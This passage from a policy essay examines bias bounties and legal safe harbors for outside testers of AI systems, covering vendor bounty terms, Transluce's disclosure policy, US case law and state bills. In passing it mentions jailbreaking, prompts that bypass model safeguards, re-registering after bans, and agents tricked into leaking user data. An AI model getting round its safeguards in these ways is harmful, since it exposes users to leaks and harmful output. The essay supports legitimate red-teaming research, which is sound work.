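These are good reasons not to call most bad outputs security vulnerabilities, but a company can still pay for reports of them. OpenAI (2026) now runs a bounty for safety problems that need not qualify as security vulnerabilities, and for one kind of agent failure it requires only that the behaviour occur at least half the time. A threshold like this would suit bias, which is also a matter of frequency. A model that prefers male candidates in 70% of otherwise identical pairs is biased, even if its choice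 in any single pair can't be predicted.

A company can also remedy a flaw without patching it by withdrawing the tool, as Twitter partly did. According to Kucenko and colleagues, Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a bounty could pay for valuable information even if it came without an immediate fix.

### How many companies take part

Kucenko and colleagues found five bias bounty programmes, all run by American organisations. These were the programmes of Twitter, the Defense Department and the two nonprofits, and a service that Bugcrowd launched in 2024. Bugcrowd's customers hire selected researchers to look for bias in a language model. Each customer controls the duration, scope, severity scores and rewards, with advice from Bugcrowd. Because the tests are private, a public search can't show how many companies have bought one.

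Companies may also accept bias reports without advertising a "bias bounty". The travel site Skyscanner gives bounty hunters a sample query for what it calls "AI Bias Testing", according to Piao and colleagues. Although Twitter's contest is the only known bias bounty run by a company on its own tool, Twitter is probably not the only company to have invited reports of bias.

Piao and colleagues looked at 264 vendors and their policies up to August 2025. They found no reporting channel at 36% of them. About 40% ran paid bounties, but only 18% (48 vendors) mentioned AI risks in their policies. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still fix them, as the coding company Cursor has done, but a researcher can't know beforehand whether such a vendor will accept her report.

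Where policies do name AI flaws, they treat some kinds very differently from others:

| Kind of flaw | Mentions as in scope | Mentions as out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Getting round a model's safeguards (jailbreaking) | 3 | 8 |
| False statements (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

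These figures count only mentions in policies, so they give no information about the many vendors that wrote nothing on AI. The ten mentions of harmful output as in scope show that some companies find such reports manageable. They don't show that ten companies pay for reports of bias, because the category also includes output that endangers software.

Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these vendors, yet only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. News coverage probably exaggerates the gap, since journalists notice an offensive chatbot more easily than a security flaw that a company quietly repaired. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track these problems through a separate reporting channel, though they don't argue that vendors must put them in scope.

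### The terms at four large companies

The four companies below all reward some reports about privacy, but they are much less willing to pay for what a model writes.

- OpenAI in 2023 excluded model safety issues because they were not "individual, discrete bugs", as TechTarget reported. Its Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026 goes further. It covers agents that an outsider can trick into leaking a user's sensitive information. It excludes jailbreaks and general breaches of content rules, and the announcement doesn't mention bias. OpenAI may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "discrete remediation steps", so the old objection survives as a condition.
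- Anthropic limits its security bounty to infrastructure and code. Flaws there that expose user data would qualify, while harmful content, jailbreaks and hallucinations do not. The terms don't name bias, but they exclude all issues with a model's content and responses. Anthropic takes safety reports at a separate email address.
- Google opened a bounty for its AI products in October 2025. It pays for leaks of sensitive data but not for alignment or content issues, SecurityWeek reported. Google wants users to report bad content through the product itself, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.
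- Microsoft lists inaccurate content among the issues that typically earn nothing in its bounty for the Copilot assistant. It does pay for some privacy flaws, such as a way to infer whether a particular record was in a model's training data, as eWeek reported in 2025. The rules of Microsoft also let it reject, at its sole discretion, any submission that it decides does not meet its criteria.

All four would probably pay nothing for a report that a model treats women worse than men, unless the report also showed some other flaw or, at OpenAI, passed the case-by-case test. When OpenAI launched its safety bounty, it also offered much less for safety flaws than for security flaws, with top rewards of $7,500 and $100,000 respectively, Quinn reported.

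Elazari expected companies to begin with vulnerability disclosure programs, which have published rules but pay nothing. Piao and colleagues count eight vendors that instead send AI problems to side channels, such as an email address or a feedback button, without a reward. A person who presses a feedback button may never learn whether anybody read her report. For these channels to lead to the market Elazari wanted, companies would at least have to publish the reports they receive and what they do about them.

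### A tester that sets its own disclosure rules

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, shows how a tester can keep more control over publication. Its August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats two kinds of flaw differently.

Transluce defines a security vulnerability as a flaw that is widely agreed to be undesirable, could soon lead to concrete harm if malicious people exploited it, and has a feasible technical fix. It generally tells the developer about such a flaw first and waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless both agree to a longer delay. Behavioural flaws include deception, manipulation, hate speech and flattery of users, and presumably biased answers, although the policy doesn't list them. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer about these flaws at all. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make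 it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or merely keep customers from choosing a safer product.

Transluce agrees with the vendors that behavioural flaws often have no quick fix, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that there is less reason to stay silent about a flaw for 60 days if the company can't fix it in that time.

Transluce's policy offers no payment, so it isn't a bounty. When Transluce needs privileged access to a system, it may sign a non-disclosure agreement that overrides the policy's normal rules, which shows how much power comes with controlling access.

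### AI-written reports and the "enough eyeballs" premise

Elazari's argument for using a crowd relied on Linus's law. One person can now use AI to produce many reports, including reports of flaws that don't exist. Anthropic's May 2026 terms allow it to close AI-written reports that are false or merely theoretical, and they require a working demonstration of every flaw. In 2025, Piao and colleagues found two other vendors whose rules covered researchers' own use of AI. Such rules suggest that AI-written reports are a real nuisance, but they don't show how big the problem is.

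Suppose, as an invented example, that a company gets 100 reports, of which 20 are valid, and that each report takes half an hour to check. The company spends 50 hours, or 2.5 hours per valid flaw. AI then brings in 900 more reports, of which 30 are valid. The extra scrutiny has helped, because the company now learns of 50 flaws instead of 20. But it spends 500 hours, or 10 hours per valid flaw, and may decide that the bounty is no longer worth running.

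In security, a company can make the reporter do much of this work by demanding proof. OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026 and added a bonus for high-quality reports, as Pogorelec (2026) described in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. OpenAI's engineers also use its models to reproduce flaws and test repairs. Part of this approach would also work for bias, since a model could rerun a reporter's paired prompts hundreds of times and count how often the answers differ. Somebody would still have to decide whether the difference was unfair, the question on which the judges of earlier contests got stuck.

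A company could also respond by admitting only testers with a track record. Kucenko and colleagues warn that stricter entry requirements might shut out people who can't code but have perspectives that the organisers lack. Elazari most wanted to bring in these ordinary users.

Cheap automated testing also weakens the argument that many outside testers will find more flaws, because a company can now do much of that testing itself. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that outside researchers would work alongside its staff, using its models to look for weaknesses in its defences. If companies can run millions of tests in-house, the better reason to involve outsiders is that they may recognise harms the company would not think to test for, and have less reason to keep quiet about them.

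## Whether a safe harbor protects people who test for bias

Elazari modeled her proposed legal protection on security bounties, but her own research had found that they protected hackers less than the Motherboard essay suggests. In January 2018, some months before the essay, she told the security conference Enigma that bounty companies and platforms sometimes shifted the risk of lawsuits and prosecution onto the hackers they had invited. That August, in the slides for *The Law and Economics of Bug Bounties*, she wrote that she had read "hundreds of terms" and found safe harbor to be the exception. She also cited other researchers, who had found a promise not to take legal action in only 17 of 77 HackerOne policies in January 2016. So most companies had not promised to leave friendly hackers alone, though they may generally have done so, as the essay says.

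The terms usually listed the systems hackers could test, but included little about whether the testing was lawful. Under some terms, submitting a bug counted as accepting the company's ordinary user licence, which usually forbids hacking. A hacker could follow the bounty's instructions and still admit to a breach of contract by sending in her report. This legal risk may have kept some flaws hidden. In a 2015 US government survey of 414 security researchers, which Elazari quotes, 60% gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor.

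Elazari's remedy, proposed in the #legalbugbounty project, was a set of standard terms that any company could adopt, much as artists adopt a Creative Commons licence. Hackers would no longer have to interpret every policy separately, companies would save on drafting, and everyone could see which companies had refused. The project contributed to disclose.io, which promotes standard terms for reporting flaws.

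### What a company can and cannot permit

Elazari's model terms use a system owner's power to authorise access. They build on wording that the Justice Department suggested in 2017, and they do four things:

- The company declares that testing within its rules is "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar laws.
- It extends this permission to Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits people from breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software.
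- The bounty's terms override the ordinary user agreement wherever the two conflict.
- If somebody else takes legal action against the tester, the company will make it known that she followed the rules.

Permission protects testers better than a promise not to sue, because the promise binds only the company that makes it, and a prosecutor can ignore it. A prosecutor who charges someone with unauthorised access has to prove that the access was unauthorised, which is hard if the system's owner authorised it in writing. But permission does not excuse other crimes. Longpre and colleagues point out that asking a model for certain kinds of images can be illegal whatever the purpose. A company also cannot permit tests on somebody else's system. Elazari tells hackers this in her wording, and she advised companies to get their suppliers' agreement in advance.

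An auditor might open 200 accounts on a hiring site for job seekers who differ only in sex, then use a script to collect the site's rankings. For a safe harbor to protect her, the site has to count an unfair ranking as a flaw she may look for. It also has to waive its bans on false information, multiple accounts and automated collection. The rankings will probably include real applicants, so a standard rule against using other people's data could still block the audit. If the site rents its ranking model from another company, that company hasn't agreed to the safe harbor.

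A safe harbor written for security might not meet any of these conditions. A company that wants people to audit its system for bias would have to write a safe harbor for that purpose.

### False accounts in court

The law on false accounts has improved since Elazari wrote. Her essay cited a 2018 decision in a lawsuit that Christian Sandvig and other researchers brought in 2016 to challenge the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One of them was Christo Wilson, her planned coauthor on the longer paper. Wilson and Alan Mislove wanted to post invented jobs and job seekers on hiring sites to check whether race, gender or age affected the rankings. They would state in each profile that it was fictitious. In March 2018 the court found that the Act did not prohibit most of the researchers' plans but did prohibit the fictitious accounts, as ACLU of DC's *Sandvig v. Barr* recounts. The court let the researchers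 argue that this prohibition violated their right to free speech.

Two years later, in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia changed its reading of the Act. It held that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not by itself a crime under the Act, though getting past a barrier such as a password check may be. The court reasoned that terms are long, change often and go mostly unread, and that criminal liability for breaking them "risks turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". Because of this holding, it did not need to decide the free speech question.

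The ruling leaves auditors with two legal risks. The court noted that breaking a site's terms may still have consequences in civil law. It also did not decide whether a cease-and-desist letter withdraws a person's permission to visit a site. Elazari had named such letters as a typical threat against researchers.

The researchers appealed because one judge's opinion did not stop the government from prosecuting them. In June 2021 the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States*, about a police officer who had misused a database he was entitled to search. The Court held that the Act does not cover someone who uses authorised access for an improper purpose. ACLU of DC, which represented the researchers, took this as confirmation of their victory and dropped the appeal. The confirmation is not quite complete, because the Court left open in a footnote whether a contract alone can close off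 access.

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Its definition covers testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability", which a biased ranking is not, at least in the ordinary sense. But another part of the policy helps auditors. Creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, which is one of their main methods, is not enough by itself to justify federal charges, and neither is breaking an access restriction in a site's terms.

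The risk of prosecution that worried Elazari in 2018 is therefore much smaller in the United States, at least for testing with false accounts. But the Justice Department could withdraw its policy, and the policy doesn't affect civil claims under the Act, as the law firm Jenner & Block noted in Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*.

Chatbots are a harder case because they usually require an account. The *Sandvig* court quoted an earlier ruling that people can violate the Act once a site has explicitly revoked their permission. So a tester who returns under a new name after a ban seems to be in a weaker position than one who only invents a job seeker, and she would benefit most from a company's promise.

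### The copyright exemption

Section 1201 allows exemptions, which the US Copyright Office reviews every three years. In the round that ended in October 2024, AI researchers asked for one covering research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including biased output. Senator Mark Warner and a section of the Justice Department supported them.

The Copyright Office refused the proposed exemption. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, who found that the researchers' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from Section 1201. Her colleague Suzy Wilson said the office was taking no position on the research itself, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

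The refusal still helped the researchers, because the Copyright Office explained that several common techniques do not violate Section 1201, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. These include writing prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, opening new accounts after a ban, and getting around a limit on the number of requests. Most tests of a chatbot for bias need only these techniques. Section 1201 has an exemption for security research, but someone who broke encryption to look for discrimination in a model would probably still be liable. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

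Perlmutter's reasoning seems right, and it shows that an exemption would have achieved little. A company could still ban a tester from its chatbot, and copyright law wouldn't require it to restore her account.

### The 2024 proposal for two safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues had proposed a remedy for this in March 2024, citing Elazari among others. They asked AI companies to promise a legal safe harbor, like those in security bounties, and a technical one. Under the technical safe harbor, a company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts and would reinstate any it had suspended by mistake. Both would cover research into any flaw in a system, including every kind of output that the company's usage policy prohibits.

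They were responding to account suspensions that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all imposed during research in the public interest. Midjourney had done so most often. It repeatedly banned an artist who was testing whether its image generator copied existing works, and the lost subscriptions in such cases can quickly add up to hundreds of dollars. They also note that when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI responded partly by alleging that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

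Their most important condition concerns who decides whether a tester acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had safe harbors for security research at the time, but reserved the "sole discretion" to make that judgment. A company could therefore withdraw protection from testers whose findings embarrassed it.

A safe harbor might also protect people who want harmful output and call it research. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on a person's conduct, judged afterwards. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose it, so misuse would be no safer than before.

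This answer is convincing for lawsuits, where a court can look back at the whole record. It is weaker for account suspensions, because a company that leaves accounts open while it checks their owners' stories also lets liars keep their access. The proposal offers two solutions. Universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse, or companies could suspend accounts first and offer a transparent appeal, ideally with independent review. Longpre and colleagues concede that a company might choose only a few partners and leave out its critics, and an appeal helps only after the suspension has stopped the research.

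In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a June 2024 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre say that safety testing adds no risk, because foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. That is probably too strong where testing produces instructions for building weapons, which a tester could leak. But it is roughly true of testing for bias, so fear of misuse is a poor reason to deny bias testers protection.

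### Which clauses reach bias

After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues found the limits somewhat unclear. The word "academic" could also exclude the ordinary users whom Elazari wanted to recruit. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

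Safe harbors are nevertheless more common in policies that mention AI. Piao and colleagues found them in 67% of the vendor policies that do (about 32 of 48) and 18% of those that don't (about 22 of 120). Together, that is roughly one in five of all the vendors they studied. The difference doesn't show that mentioning AI leads a company to protect testers, because policies that mention AI are more detailed in nearly every respect. The count also includes clauses that may not protect people who test for bias. IBM (2025), for example, promises protection for research into a "security flaw or vulnerability", the same words the Justice Department uses.

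In January 2026, HackerOne announced a safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). According to *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for further guidance but was not waiting for it.

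The definitions differ as follows:

| Text | What the tester may look for | Does it reach bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice, 2022 | A "security flaw or vulnerability" | Not by definition, but a separate passage covers false accounts |
| IBM, 2025 | A "security flaw or vulnerability" | Probably not |
| Longpre and colleagues, 2024 (proposal) | Any flaw in the system | Yes, if bias counts as a flaw |
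| HackerOne, 2026 | A "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" | Arguably |

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* doesn't mention bias, but "unintended outcome" is broad enough to include a model that prefers men. It also exempts testers from terms of service that would interfere with their research, which could cover false accounts. A bias tester could still run into trouble in several places:

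- A company may say that it intended the outcome.
- The tester must use her findings primarily to promote the security or safety of the system or its users. When a bank scores loan applicants with a model, the bank is the user, and the applicants may not count.
- The statement covers research that the tester reports to the company, so an auditor who only publishes may have no protection.
- It doesn't promise that she will keep her account, although the exemption from the terms of service would remove the usual ground for a ban.

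The first two problems would disappear if HackerOne added the words "including unfair treatment of any person" to its definition.

HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, but customers must enable the AI version themselves, according to its guide *Safe Harbor*. Enabling it doesn't change a program's scope. The guide says that a company should not decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith, and may not withdraw the protection retroactively. It refers the two sides to best practices if they disagree, but doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute.

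Elazari's ideas are recognisable in the guide, which compares standard safe harbors to Creative Commons licences and names disclose.io. It also lists the Federation memo among the recommendations that the AI version follows, and the memo is based on the paper that cites Elazari. These citations link her work to terms that companies can adopt today, but they don't show that HackerOne would have written the terms differently without her.

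### State bills and Congress

In August 2026, disclose.io reviewed ten bills on advanced AI from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four of the bills had become law. None of the ten has a safe harbor for good-faith, authorised security research done with the help of an AI model. Such research might use a chatbot to look for holes in a bank's website, whereas bias testing examines the chatbot itself, so the finding doesn't settle whether any of the bills protects bias testers.

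None of the ten bills creates an offence for researchers either. Instead, disclose.io fears that developers with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks may make their models refuse more requests that merely look like hacking, though it says this is an inference. Bias testers have less to fear from this, since a request to compare two CVs doesn't look like a cyberattack.

Connecticut's law comes closest to Elazari's approach. It defines a cyberattack as access that damages data or a system and is either unauthorised or beyond what the owner has granted. An authorised test therefore falls outside the definition, but the law doesn't forbid developers from blocking such tests.

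Klyman and colleagues asked Congress for both parts of Elazari's proposal, payment and protection, and called the first part "algorithmic bug bounties". Congress had already told the Defense Department to develop a bounty for the foundation models it uses, but only for security vulnerabilities. Their draft text would add "unsafe model behaviors", but it doesn't define the phrase or mention bias, so a biased model may or may not qualify. The draft would also have the department ensure, where appropriate, that its contracts allow for participation in the bounty. This matters because the department can't authorise outsiders to test a supplier's model.

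To protect researchers, they wanted Congress to add generative AI to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill with a safe harbor for research on social media. Unlike a private contract, a statute could cover companies that have never offered a bounty. It may also be the only way to reach some of them, since Klyman and colleagues report that multiple companies had said they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to.
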